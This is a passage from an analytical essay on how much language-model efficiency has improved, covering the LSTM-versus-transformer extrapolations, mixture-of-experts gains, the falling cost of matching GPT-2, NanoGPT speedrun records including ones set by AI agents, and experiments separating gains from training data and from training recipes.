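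The split between the first two steps depends on how well each design balances weights and data. The gain of 352 comes from comparing well-balanced LSTMs with a transformer that followed Kaplan's advice and so was poorly balanced, though nobody in 2012 knew the right balance for an LSTM either. When both designs are well balanced, the gain from the architecture is about 352 × 3.7, or 1,300, which is close to the 1,400 from the rounded fits. It would be just as reasonable to credit the architecture with the whole 88% and treat the Chinchilla correction as undoing a mistake.

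Switching from LSTMs to transformers also changes more than attention. The transformer has residual connections and normalization at every layer, and its depth grows with its width, up to 16 layers in the largest model here. The LSTM has one layer at every size. The 352 therefore includes all three inventions on Byrnes's list, and the experiments don't separate their effects.

### Growth that depends on the reference

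Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a company trained the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year with more compute and no algorithmic changes, the model's efficiency compared with an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year. Compared with an ordinary dense transformer, which uses all its weights for every token, the model would always be twice as efficient, so the growth would be 0%.

The 63% follows from the slopes. If training compute grows 4.4-fold a year and the gain rises with compute to the power of 0.33, the gain grows by a factor of 4.4^0.33, or about 1.63, each year. Both rates are correct for the same models.

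A claim such as "algorithms improve threefold a year" is therefore incomplete without the design used for comparison. This matters most for forecasts. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a fast rate measured against an old design doesn't guarantee that new models will keep improving on current ones at that rate. Someone who has already switched from LSTMs to transformers can't gain from that switch again. What happens to the rate if compute stops growing is a separate question.

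The same effect makes good ideas hard to recognize in small tests. At 10¹⁵ FLOPs, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is about as large as the combined gain from a few routine improvements. A design that improves faster with scale could even look worse than the old one there, and a laboratory would drop it.

### A long extrapolation from a weak baseline

The growing gain depends on two straight lines, which Gundlach and colleagues extend far beyond their data. Epoch AI criticizes them for "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude", since the transformer runs stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOPs and the LSTM runs below 10¹⁷. The LSTM line has to hold even further, for more than eight orders of magnitude past the last measurement, because an LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to match a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²². Even the 29-fold gap at a loss of 4.4 depends partly on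 extrapolation, because the LSTM's fitted line reaches that loss only at about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs.

Over such distances, small errors in an exponent produce enormous errors in the total. The team varied the difference between the transformer's and the LSTM's exponents by a quarter in each direction, or only about 0.006. When they held the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs at its measured value, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they held the coefficients fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The first test is fairer because the second also changes losses that the experiments had already measured. The first range still includes the 22,000-fold estimate.

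The statistical error on each exponent is at most 0.001, but this understates the uncertainty. A careful study that Gundlach and colleagues use as a check found exponents from 0.092 to 0.106 for transformers alone. Their own totals have also changed considerably. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives 6,930 for the same period, twice the latest figure. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the team's earlier summary, attributes 91% of the gains at the largest budgets of 2025 to the two scale-dependent changes. The share attributed to these changes varied much less across revisions than the total did.

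Treating the gain from the modern components as independent of scale is also a judgment call. The transformer with these components has an exponent of 0.093, slightly higher than the retro transformer's 0.089. If that difference is real, the gain of 1.33 measured at small scale would roughly double by 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, and the total gain would roughly double too.

The LSTM in these experiments may have been worse than a well-designed LSTM of the same size. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little written about scaling LSTMs. They did test some of their design choices. They left out dropout because a small LSTM reached a loss of 5.9 without it and 6.5 with the settings recommended in 2017. Two layers did worse than one at every size, which matches earlier findings for small LSTMs, including Droppo and Elibol's 2021 work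 on speech models.

But the two-layer LSTM also had a lower exponent than the one-layer version, which is odd because Google's translation system used eight-layer LSTMs successfully. This suggests that the larger LSTMs weren't training as well as they could. The recipe also sent gradients back through only 32 tokens at a time, which makes it harder to learn from anything earlier. The team admits that undiscovered "golden" settings could narrow the gap or change its slope. Something similar happened with plain gradient descent, which people long thought was hopeless for transformers until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap with Adam.

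The short texts could bias the comparison the other way, because a transformer can make little use of its access to distant words in only 128 tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had found LSTMs about as good as transformers on tokens early in a text, so a large gap at 128 tokens is surprising and perhaps another sign that the LSTM was badly tuned. With longer texts and a better LSTM, the gap might be larger or smaller.

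### What modern LSTMs do at scale

Better evidence on whether recurrence itself scales badly comes from newer recurrent networks, which other teams have trained at realistic sizes. The researchers behind *ParaRNN* put modified LSTM and GRU cells into a transformer-style stack, with normalization, residual paths and feed-forward layers. At about 400 million weights, their GRU was clearly worse than a transformer. At 7 billion weights the order had reversed:

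| Model, about 7 billion weights | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Mamba2 | 8.62 |
| Modified LSTM | 9.16 |
| Modified GRU | 9.19 |
| Transformer | 9.55 |

Based on the lines that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, an old LSTM with that much compute would have a loss about 0.5 higher than a retro transformer's. The modified LSTM's loss was 0.04 lower than the transformer's. Unlike in the old cells, each number in its memory depends only on its own past value and not on the other numbers, and the stack includes a small convolution taken from Mamba. The result therefore shows that a network without attention can keep up with a transformer if it has the rest of the transformer's block, but not that the LSTM of 2017 could.

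*xLSTM Scaling Laws* covers the range of compute that the MIT study could only extrapolate to. Its team trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion weights, using up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOPs. At 22 tokens per weight, the exponent was 0.047 for the xLSTM and 0.050 for the transformer, and the xLSTM had the lower loss at every compute budget. The exponents are so close that the transformer would close the gap only very slowly as compute grows.

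These exponents look much smaller than the MIT team's 0.093 because the fits leave out the irreducible loss. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that this omission alone can cut an exponent by more than half. The two designs can still be compared, because both fits leave it out. However, the xLSTM's developers ran the study, and they trained on texts of 8,192 tokens, a length at which attention requires much arithmetic that the xLSTM avoids. The xLSTM also updates its memory without feeding the previous output back in, so it resembles linear attention more than it resembles the LSTM of 2017.

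Given these results, I would treat 352 as a rough estimate of the gap between two complete designs, the LSTM of 2017 and the transformer, and not as a measure of what attention contributed. The gap may well have been that large, but attention was probably not the only way to close it. Some combination of depth, residual connections, normalization and parallel training might have improved recurrent networks about as much, if anyone had assembled it in time.

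### Mixture-of-experts as a third scale-dependent change

Gundlach and colleagues assign mixture-of-experts a constant gain of 2, which they took from earlier comparisons. Newer measurements suggest that the gain grows with scale and that 2 is too low for large models.

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, called experts. For every token, a small network called a router scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. In one common arrangement, the router picks 4 of 64 experts and an additional shared expert processes every token, so about 8% of the experts process a given token. The model can therefore store a great deal in its weights while the arithmetic per token stays low.

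Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group to measure the gain of mixture-of-experts models over dense transformers. The gain rose as the share of active experts fell and, for a fixed design, grew as a power law of compute. For a model with 3.1% of its experts active, their formula predicted a gain of more than 7 at 10²² FLOPs.

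They tested the prediction by training two models on the same trillion tokens. The dense model had 6.1 billion weights. The mixture-of-experts model had 17.5 billion but used only 0.85 billion for each token, so it needed about a seventh of the arithmetic. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower training loss and did slightly better on a range of tests. This comparison comes from real training runs at about the scale in question, so it is stronger evidence than anything behind the flat 2.

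Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites this result and another study, which found a gain that also rises with compute and is already 20 at 10²⁰ FLOPs. The two studies give different gains for the same amount of compute, so the exponent is still uncertain.

A commenter on a forum post about the MIT study, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, suggested why older work reported low figures for mixture-of-experts models. The commenter cited measurements in which a model that uses one weight in 8 gains a factor of 3 and a model that uses one in 32 gains a factor of 6, but only with 3 and 6 times as many tokens per active weight as a dense model. Many earlier comparisons gave both kinds of model the same number of tokens per active weight, which left the mixture-of-experts model with too little data and hid much of its advantage.

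Replacing 2 with 7 raises the total from 3,360 to about 12,000, which is within a factor of two of the estimate from published results. With that total, 97% of the doublings depend on scale. But 7 is too high for the period up to 2023, because Tian and colleagues tested a 2025 design with far more and smaller experts than most earlier models had. The growth rate against dense transformers would also no longer be 0%, because the gain from a fixed mixture-of-experts design would rise every year with the budget.

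## The falling cost of matching GPT-2

The MIT team's total depends on a hypothetical LSTM trained with far more compute than any real LSTM has had. GPT-2 allows a more direct comparison. OpenAI trained it in 2019, and in January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, used nanochat, his small open-source program for building language models, to train a model that did as well on a set of tests. The difference in cost reflects every kind of progress at once, including cheaper chips and better data.

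### From $43,000 to $73

Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, estimates that GPT-2 cost $43,008 to train, based on 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. This is a reconstruction from a 2019 Reddit thread and a model card on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, not OpenAI's own figure. The $73 cost of matching GPT-2 is better documented. The training log shows a run of 10,949 seconds, or 3.04 hours, on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips that rents for about $24 an hour. The cost therefore fell by a factor of 589, which Karpathy rounds to 600. Neither figure includes failed experiments or salaries.

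The two models match on CORE, a score that combines 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. GPT-2 scores 0.2565 and nanochat's model scores 0.2585. Karpathy turned the comparison into a public contest to beat GPT-2's score in the least training time, and nanochat's *Leaderboard* lists the records up to 9 March. RepoPilot, which automatically summarizes software projects, lists one more record.

| Date in 2026 | Hours | Cost at $24 an hour | Main change |
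|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | $73 | First record |
| 2 February | 2.91 | $70 | 8-bit arithmetic |
| 5 February | 2.76 | $66 | Larger batches |
| 3 March | 2.02 | $48 | New dataset |
| 9 March | 1.80 | $43 | Changes found by AI agents |
| 14 March | 1.65 | $40 | More automated research |

At $40, matching GPT-2 costs less than a thousandth of what it did in 2019. The largest step was switching from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, to Nvidia's ClimbMix dataset, which cut the training time by 27%. Karpathy had tried several other datasets without success. However, seven identical runs with the new data scored between 0.251 and 0.268, and three missed GPT-2's score, so the record relies on the average of all seven.

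### Dividing up the 600

Steven Byrnes, whose 2021 exchange about outer algorithms opened the question, returned to it in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He offered a rough split of the 600-fold drop:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | Epoch AI's estimate that a dollar buys 30% more FLOPs each year |
| Learning algorithms | 5 | Guess |
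| Engineering | 2.5 | Guess |
| Better data | 8 | Guess |

The hardware factor is 1.3⁷, or about 6.3, and is the only one that comes from a measured trend. The other three have to multiply to about 100 to account for the rest of the 600, but Byrnes cites nothing that determines the size of each. He presented the split as a check that his general view was compatible with nanochat, and wrote that he hadn't scrutinized it very hard.

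Figures for the two training runs make a partial check possible. The cost of a run is

cost = FLOPs / (share of peak speed achieved × peak FLOPs per dollar)

The nanochat log lists 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs of training compute. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, and Karpathy puts its training data at 100 billion tokens. At 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, that implies 9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The TPU has a peak speed of 420 trillion operations a second, and the H100 has a peak of 989 trillion at the 16-bit precision used for the first record.

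| | GPT-2 | nanochat | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOPs | 9 × 10²⁰ | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 21 |
| Peak FLOPs per dollar | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 6.3 |
| Share of peak achieved | 11% | 50% | 4.5 |

The hardware saving agrees with Byrnes's. The other two savings depend on how many tokens GPT-2 was trained on, which OpenAI didn't report. If it was trained on 200 billion, the saving in FLOPs doubles to 42 and the engineering saving halves to about 2.3. Byrnes's numbers are almost the same, at 40 for algorithms and data together (5 × 8) and 2.5 for engineering. A combined saving of 40 from algorithms and data is therefore plausible, but this calculation can't show how much came from each.

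Hans Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, made a similar calculation for an earlier replication of GPT-2, which cost Karpathy $672 in 2024. Starting from $50,000, Gundlach attributed a factor of 10 to hardware and 3 to fewer FLOPs, which leaves about 2.5 for engineering (he writes 2.25). He warns that the inputs could easily be off by a factor of four. His hardware factor uses the H100's speed for 8-bit arithmetic. The chip is half as fast at 16 bits, which raises the engineering factor to about 4.5, the same as in the table.

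Gundlach gives better data less credit than Byrnes does, writing that "it is not the data, but how you use it". OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same 40 gigabytes of text ten times or more, whereas the replications use most documents only once. A larger supply of equally good text would have helped in 2019 too. He guesses that better text, with the amount held fixed, saved a factor of 2 to 4. If so, Byrnes's factor of 8 combines the effects of better text and more text. Separating them would require controlled experiments on training data, which neither of them ran.

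### Engineering gains and their ceiling

Engineering here means getting more useful work out of the same chips. The best-known example is FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022. It computes exactly the same function as standard attention but moves much less data.

A graphics chip has a large main memory and, next to each processing unit, a small and much faster one. Standard attention writes the whole table of scores to main memory, reads it back to apply the softmax, writes the resulting weights and reads them again to combine the values. The processing units spend much of their time waiting for these transfers. For 2,048 tokens, the table has 4.2 million entries per head, or 8 MiB at two bytes each, so the two writes and two reads move 32 MiB. The queries, keys, values and outputs for a head of size 64 take up only 1 MiB in total.

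FlashAttention handles the tokens in blocks small enough for the fast memory. The difficulty is that the softmax divides by the total of a whole row, which isn't known until the last block. The solution is to keep running totals and divide at the end. In the earlier example, "barked" had exponentials of 1, 7.39 and 2.72 for its three tokens. After "The" and "dog", the running total is 8.39 and the weighted sum of values is (10, 73.9). Adding "barked" makes them 11.11 and (37.2, 101.1), and dividing gives (3.3, 9.1), as before. The full table never goes to main memory. (Real implementations also rescale the totals as they go, to keep the exponentials from overflowing.)

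FlashAttention slightly increases the number of FLOPs, because it recomputes the attention scores during backpropagation instead of storing them. Most studies of algorithmic progress measure compute in FLOPs, so by their measure FlashAttention contributed nothing, although according to Byrnes it made some training runs about three times faster.

A commenter on his post pointed out that the threefold gain applies only to attention, and that the rest of a transformer was already efficient. If attention took 30% of the training time, making it three times faster would shorten the run by 20%. Even if attention took no time, the run would be only 1.43 times faster.

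The hardware sets a harder limit, because a run that achieves 50% of peak speed can at most double its speed on the same chips at the same precision, and numbers can't have fewer than one bit. Byrnes therefore thinks engineering gains can't keep compounding year after year. Published figures listed by another commenter support him. Large training runs achieved 30% of peak speed for Megatron-LM in 2019, 46% for PaLM in 2022, and 39% for Llama 4 in 2025. Each generation of chips and each larger cluster brought new delays, so most of the engineers' work went into preventing a decline.

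Gundlach argues that much of this work is still needed to build larger models, because moving data between chips and storing it limits how big a model can get. A cost comparison at the size of GPT-2 misses this benefit, much as ImageNet comparisons at AlexNet's accuracy missed the benefit of residual connections.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The speedrun began in 2024 as a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The target is a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text. Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, achieved that loss. Because everyone uses the same data, chips and target, better datasets and cheaper chips can't explain the gains.

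The first entry, in May 2024, took 45 minutes. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the time had fallen to 3 minutes by January 2025. The early steps in the table come from the record history in *modded nanogpt*, the contest's code repository, and the later ones come from *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026).

| Change | Before | After | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
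| Tuned learning rate, rotary encoding | 45 min | 31.4 min | 1.43 |
| Muon optimizer | 31.4 min | 24.9 min | 1.26 |
| Squared ReLU and other changes | 22.3 min | 15.2 min | 1.47 |
| Lookup table for pairs of tokens | 104.9 s | 99.3 s | 1.06 |
| Smaller queries and keys, more 8-bit arithmetic | 73.8 s | 67.8 s | 1.09 |
| Larger lookup table, fewer layers, new optimizer and other changes | 67.6 s | 39.9 s | 1.69 |
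| N-gram hints | 39.9 s | 6.7 s | 5.95 |

Muon is an optimizer for tables of weights. An ordinary update is usually much stronger in a few directions than in the rest. If it would move the weights by 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, Muon moves them by about the same amount in both, so the weaker directions also get trained. Large language models such as Kimi K2 have since used Muon. Software changes also brought gains. Byrnes notes that one upgrade of PyTorch, the standard library for deep learning, brought a 9% gain in 2024. In a commenter's statistical analysis, the clearest break in the trend came at the switch to FlexAttention, a tool for efficiently restricting attention to part of the text. Later records brought smaller gains, and most since January 2025 shortened the training time by less than 3%.

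For the last step in the table, Herman Brunborg used the machine's otherwise idle processors to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of training text. It records which tokens most often followed each short sequence of tokens, or n-gram. The model takes these tokens as extra input and learns how much weight to give them. On some passages from *Moby-Dick* and other rarely repeated texts, the loss fell from between 3.4 and 4.6 to below 0.2. Many of those passages were probably not in the model's own training text.

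This does improve text prediction, and it raised the total speedup to about 400-fold. But it also uses far more of the dataset than earlier entries did, and the finished model needs its table, so the result provides little evidence of how quickly a network can learn without one. Karpathy's nanochat also relies on lookup tables, though to a lesser extent. Its tables hold about 150 million weights and add almost no arithmetic.

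Gundlach examined the records up to March 2026, when the speedup was about 30-fold. He had AI models estimate the FLOPs behind each entry and concluded that nearly all of the gain came from doing less arithmetic, with only a factor of 1.1 from engineering. That factor looks somewhat low, since by a rough count the purely software changes in Brunborg's list from that period multiply to about 1.2. But a small factor is expected if engineering gains have a ceiling, because the starting code already included FlashAttention and other optimizations.

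The 30-fold gain took less than two years, but Gundlach spreads it over the seven years since GPT-2 because the first entry used something close to the 2019 recipe and many of the early records only adopted published methods. That gives a gain of 1.6 times a year. He also found similar gains in models with 124 million and 1.5 billion weights, though they were slightly larger in the small ones. None of the changes clearly became more valuable with scale, and Keller Jordan, who started the contest, expects some of them not to work in larger models. Karpathy found that several speedrun tricks failed in nanochat, and that a batch size tuned on a 12-layer model was half the size that worked best for a 26-layer one.

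### Records by AI agents

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* found in 2025 that AI agents struggled to reproduce speedrun records people had already set, even with detailed hints. By March 2026, agents were improving on Karpathy's own work. An automated research program experimented on a 12-layer nanochat model, and the changes it made also worked on the 24-layer model, shortening the record time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

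The company Recursive reports in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* that its system got a small nanochat model to the same loss 1.3 times faster. In June, Wang (2026) announced that Recursive's system had also cut the speedrun time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, but Brunborg's list of records doesn't include the new time.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a test on a separate track. Contestants on this track try to reach the target in as few steps as possible and may change only the optimizer and related settings. Two agents, based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, made about 10,000 runs in two weeks. The better one needed 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. The agents tuned and combined known methods well, but when Prime Intellect required them to propose something new, none of their ideas beat the baseline.

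People soon moved ahead again. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 newer and older models on the same track. The best, Claude Fable 5, got down to 2,726 steps, closing 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, which would therefore be about 2,600 steps.

### Four times a year?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that AI companies regularly find "compute multipliers". He put most of them at around 1.2, some at about 2 and a very few at about 10. In 2020 his team had published a rate of 1.68 times a year, equivalent to the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown found for ImageNet. He thought progress had sped up since then and guessed that the rate was now "maybe ~4x/year".

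Byrnes calculates that a fourfold gain every year for seven years would multiply to about 16,000, which he considers absurd. He suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a company uses its chips at 60% of peak speed, then buys more and drops to 40% because of communication delays. Its engineers then restore the 60%. Someone could call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but it only returns the company to its original efficiency, and the growth in compute already includes the added chips. The same happens when engineers adapt training code to a new chip that supports lower-precision arithmetic, a gain that outsiders would record as cheaper hardware.

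Byrnes estimates that the core learning algorithm has improved by a factor of less than 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year, apart from the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction. He multiplies 3 for mixture-of-experts, at most 1.5 for the smaller components in the MIT ablations, and 2 for everything the MIT team left out. The factor of 2 is a guess, and the factor of 3 is probably too low for large models, as Ant Group's measurements showed.

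One commenter pointed out that Amodei had described the rate "today", so it was unfair to multiply it over seven years. Byrnes changed his wording but doubted that progress had been much slower in 2020, when there were more easy improvements left to find. Other commenters replied that far more researchers now work on the problem, and that recent progress looks faster to them. Amodei's passage doesn't make clear whether the 4 includes hardware improvements. Even if it does, that rate since 2019 would have brought the cost of matching GPT-2 below $3 by January 2026, but the actual cost was $73. This is evidence against a constant rate of 4 over the whole period, but not against a rate of 4 in recent years. A model as small as GPT-2 also gains little from improvements that depend on scale.

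Other objections concerned what Byrnes had left out. One commenter listed 15 techniques in DeepSeek and Kimi models that the MIT team hadn't tested, and put the gain from Muon alone at a factor of 2. A member of the MIT team replied that the study only went up to 2023. The commenter also noted that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a test of everyday reasoning with a tenth of their compute. Byrnes attributed this at least partly to data, since Gopher's training collection had about 20 times as much text from books. Because Gopher was the older model, its advantage reflects differences between developers rather than improvement in methods over time.

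Another commenter thought that training methods such as reinforcement learning should count, because they let a small model match a much larger one that lacks them. Byrnes agreed that they matter but had put them in a separate category because he didn't think Amodei's multipliers referred to them. Someone else pointed out that FineWeb-Edu was filtered with an algorithm, which makes even the line between data and algorithms partly a matter of definition.

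Byrnes cares about the total because it bears on an older debate about whether researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency that the available data and hardware allow, or instead make a long series of improvements that together save orders of magnitude. He thinks the history of language models favors the first view. A commenter urged him to look at the speedrun, which fits that view poorly. Contestants started from code that experts had already optimized and, without n-gram hints, still made training 68 times faster, mostly through small steps. Byrnes could reply that many of those steps work only in small models. Testing that would require running them all together at a much larger scale.

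## Model recipes against training data, 2019 to 2025

The NanoGPT speedrun keeps the dataset fixed, and the falling cost of matching GPT-2 reflects both better text and every other kind of progress. Training old recipes on new text and new recipes on old text can separate the effect of the text from that of the recipe. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, and Jerry Han did this with small models in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026).

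### Crossing recipes with datasets

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose an open training recipe and a public dataset to represent what people knew at the time. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and differ in optimizer, position encoding, normalization, activation function and initial weights. The first dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last, Ultra-FineWeb, has about a trillion English tokens that a classifier selected from a much larger collection. Patel and Han trained combinations of recipe and dataset at several compute budgets of up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

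That is about a ninetieth of the estimated compute for GPT-2. At 20 tokens per weight, it is enough to train a model with 290 million weights on 5.8 billion tokens of text. Even OpenWebText has that much, so the hundredfold growth in the supply of text hardly matters at this size, and the experiment mainly measures how good the text is.

The experiment starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer with residual connections and layer normalization. Every recipe therefore includes all three inventions on Byrnes's list, and the experiment measures only the refinements that came afterwards.

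### Test scores instead of loss

Researchers usually compare recipes by their loss on the same held-out text. That doesn't work well when the training text varies, because a model has a lower loss on text that resembles what it trained on. A model trained on OpenWebText would look best on pages linked from Reddit, and one trained on Ultra-FineWeb would look best on educational pages. Testing each model on held-out text from its own dataset would be worse, since a model trained and tested on one repeated sentence would have a loss near zero.

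Patel and Han therefore used test scores. *OLMES* (2024) is a standard for running ten multiple-choice tests of school science, general knowledge and everyday reasoning. The questions have two to five possible answers, so a model that guessed would average about 33%. Scores are noisier than loss, so Patel and Han repeated some runs with different random seeds to reduce the noise.

They plotted test scores, instead of loss, against training compute and measured the horizontal distance between curves. This distance gives a compute-equivalent gain, or multiplier.

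### Two-thirds data, one-third recipe

At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, six years of better data were worth a factor of 12.0 and six years of better recipes a factor of 3.7:

| | Gain over six years | Gain per year | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0 | 1.51 | 3.6 | 66% |
| Better recipes | 3.7 | 1.24 | 1.9 | 34% |
| Product of the two | 44 | 1.9 | 5.5 | 100% |
| Both together, as estimated | 15 | 1.57 | 3.9 | |

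Patel and Han's headline result is that data contributed 3.24 times as much as recipes, which is data's 12.0-fold gain divided by recipes' 3.7-fold gain. That ratio is a poor guide to how much each contributed. Gains of 324 and 100 would have the same ratio, although data would account for only 56% of the doublings. So would gains of 3.24 and 1, where recipes would have contributed nothing. Counted in doublings, data contributed 1.9 times as much as recipes, or about two-thirds of the total.

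### Do the two gains multiply?

Patel and Han describe improvements in recipes and data as mostly independent, so that a better recipe helps about equally with any dataset. If their multipliers were independent, a 2025 recipe with 2025 data would need 44 times less compute than the 2019 pair. But their estimated combined rate, a factor of 1.57 a year, gives only 15 over six years. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that the new recipe reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 by itself, but only about 1.25 when the new data is already in use.

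The evidence for independence is that a linear model, which adds an effect for the recipe to an effect for the data, explains 88% of the variance in test scores. This is not decisive, because an additive model can fit well even when the two effects are not independent. The four gains in question are 1 for the old recipe and data, 3.7 for the new recipe alone, 12 for the new data alone and 15 for both. The last gain is a third of what independence predicts, yet an additive model fitted to the logarithms of the four gains still explains 94% of their variance, because the data has such a large effect of its own.

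The fit also uses scores, and effects that add in points don't necessarily multiply in compute. In an invented example, suppose a new recipe always adds 4 points. With old text, ten times the compute also adds 4 points, so the recipe is worth a factor of 10 in compute. With new text, ten times the compute adds 8 points, so the same recipe is worth only a factor of 3.2. The points still add, but the combined saving in compute is about a third of the product of the two separate savings. Test scores of small models may well behave like this, because they stay near the guessing rate for a while before rising.

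Some of the gap could also be noise. The 88% comes from a grid of runs at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, a third of the largest budget. Each combination of recipe and data had only one run, so an odd score could reflect either chance or a real interaction between the two. The results for the GPT-NeoX recipe and a dataset called the Pile were out of line with the rest. Compounding also magnifies small errors. If the true joint rate were 1.7 a year instead of 1.57, the six-year total would be 24.

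The split between data and recipes hardly depends on any of this. With a joint gain of 15, the Shapley values are 72% for data and 28% for recipes. The total gain is much less certain. A joint gain of 15 means the compute needed halves every 18 months, and a gain of 44 means it halves every 13 months. Both rates are slower than the halving every eight months that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023, perhaps because their period includes the arrival of the transformer and their models were often far larger.

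### What small models can't show about recipes

Patel and Han think work on recipes was still important, mainly because it made large amounts of compute usable. As models, texts and chip clusters grow, gradients explode or vanish, memory runs out, and training becomes too slow to finish. The remedies they list include mixture-of-experts, more efficient forms of attention, FlashAttention and better-placed normalization. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the newest recipe in the experiment, lists more stable training as one of its aims.

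The GPT-2 recipe has none of those problems at 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Small tests can miss the benefit of a method, as with residual connections, which did almost nothing for an 18-layer network. The 3.7 figure is therefore a fair estimate of what newer recipes save in a small run, but it is probably too low for a large one.

### Tests that resemble the filtered text

Patel and Han also point out that the tests resemble the text that modern filters select. The history of Ultra-FineWeb shows how close the connection is. In *Ultra-FineWeb*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe a classifier that learned to recognize good pages from examples such as textbooks, AI-written educational text and answers to instructions. To judge candidate text, they trained a nearly finished model with a billion weights on 10 billion more tokens, 30% of them from the candidate text, and checked whether it improved. This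 took about 110 chip-hours, compared with 1,200 for training a model from scratch on 100 billion tokens, so they could try many versions of the filter.

They then evaluated the finished dataset on nine of the ten tests in OLMES. These scores are for models with 1.2 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens. The classifier selected its pages from FineWeb.

| Test | FineWeb | Ultra-FineWeb | Difference |
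|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 59.2% | 70.6% | +11.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25.2% | 35.7% | +10.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 22.2% | 26.2% | +4.0 |
| MMLU | 28.8% | 32.2% | +3.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 34.3% | 36.5% | +2.1 |
| Social IQa | 39.0% | 39.6% | +0.7 |
| PIQA | 73.3% | 73.7% | +0.4 |
| Winogrande | 55.6% | 55.8% | +0.2 |
| HellaSwag | 42.9% | 42.8% | −0.2 |

The two ARC tests, made up of school science questions, account for two-thirds of the total improvement. The filter made almost no difference on the last four tests, which are mostly about everyday situations. If OLMES had more tests like HellaSwag and fewer like ARC, the multiplier for data would probably be well below 12. The gain is useful for a model meant to answer science questions, but it isn't a general improvement in handling text.

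### When filtering stops helping

The benefit of filtering may also shrink as training runs grow. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier comparison of models with about a billion weights. After 8 billion tokens, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a strictly filtered version of FineWeb, did better on HellaSwag than one trained on FineWeb. After 380 billion tokens, the FineWeb model was ahead on HellaSwag, PIQA and Winogrande. By the usual rule of thumb, the longer run takes about 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, about 200 times Patel and Han's largest budget.

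Such reversals can mislead developers, who usually choose their data with small training runs. *DataDecide* (2025) measures how well that method works, using 25 datasets and 14 model sizes, but its largest models have a billion weights, so it can't detect reversals that appear only in larger models.

The strongest evidence comes from the raw text of DataComp-LM, a project for comparing ways of selecting training data while keeping the training recipe the same. Its pool holds 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The project's own filtered dataset, DCLM-Baseline, keeps only about 1% of the archive, and Wang and colleagues cite it as proof that choosing pages with a classifier improves a model. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, started from the same pool and found that with enough compute, leaving the data unfiltered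 worked best.

They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from the pool and applied five filters to it. The loosest, which only required a few common English words, kept half the text, and the full DCLM-Baseline procedure kept 2.1%. They then trained models of different sizes for as long as it helped, going through the text repeatedly. At 15 million weights, most of the filters produced better models than the raw text however long training lasted, but at 330 million or more, the raw text eventually produced better models than any of the five.

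Mohri and colleagues measured loss on three outside collections, so their comparison could have had the problem that Patel and Han avoided. The bias should have favoured the filtered text, because one collection was FineWeb-Edu and another was AI-written educational text. But training on the raw text gave lower loss on all three.

Adding pages with their words in random order to the training sample improved a model with 330 million weights, except in the most extreme case, where the model had not finished learning from the data. A shuffled page about France still contains "Paris", so a large enough model can learn something from it.

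They offer a simple mathematical model of why size matters. Suppose the text consists of several unrelated kinds, and a model has *r* slots, each of which can learn one kind. The best possible error is

error = noise + σ²_(r+1) + σ²_(r+2) + …

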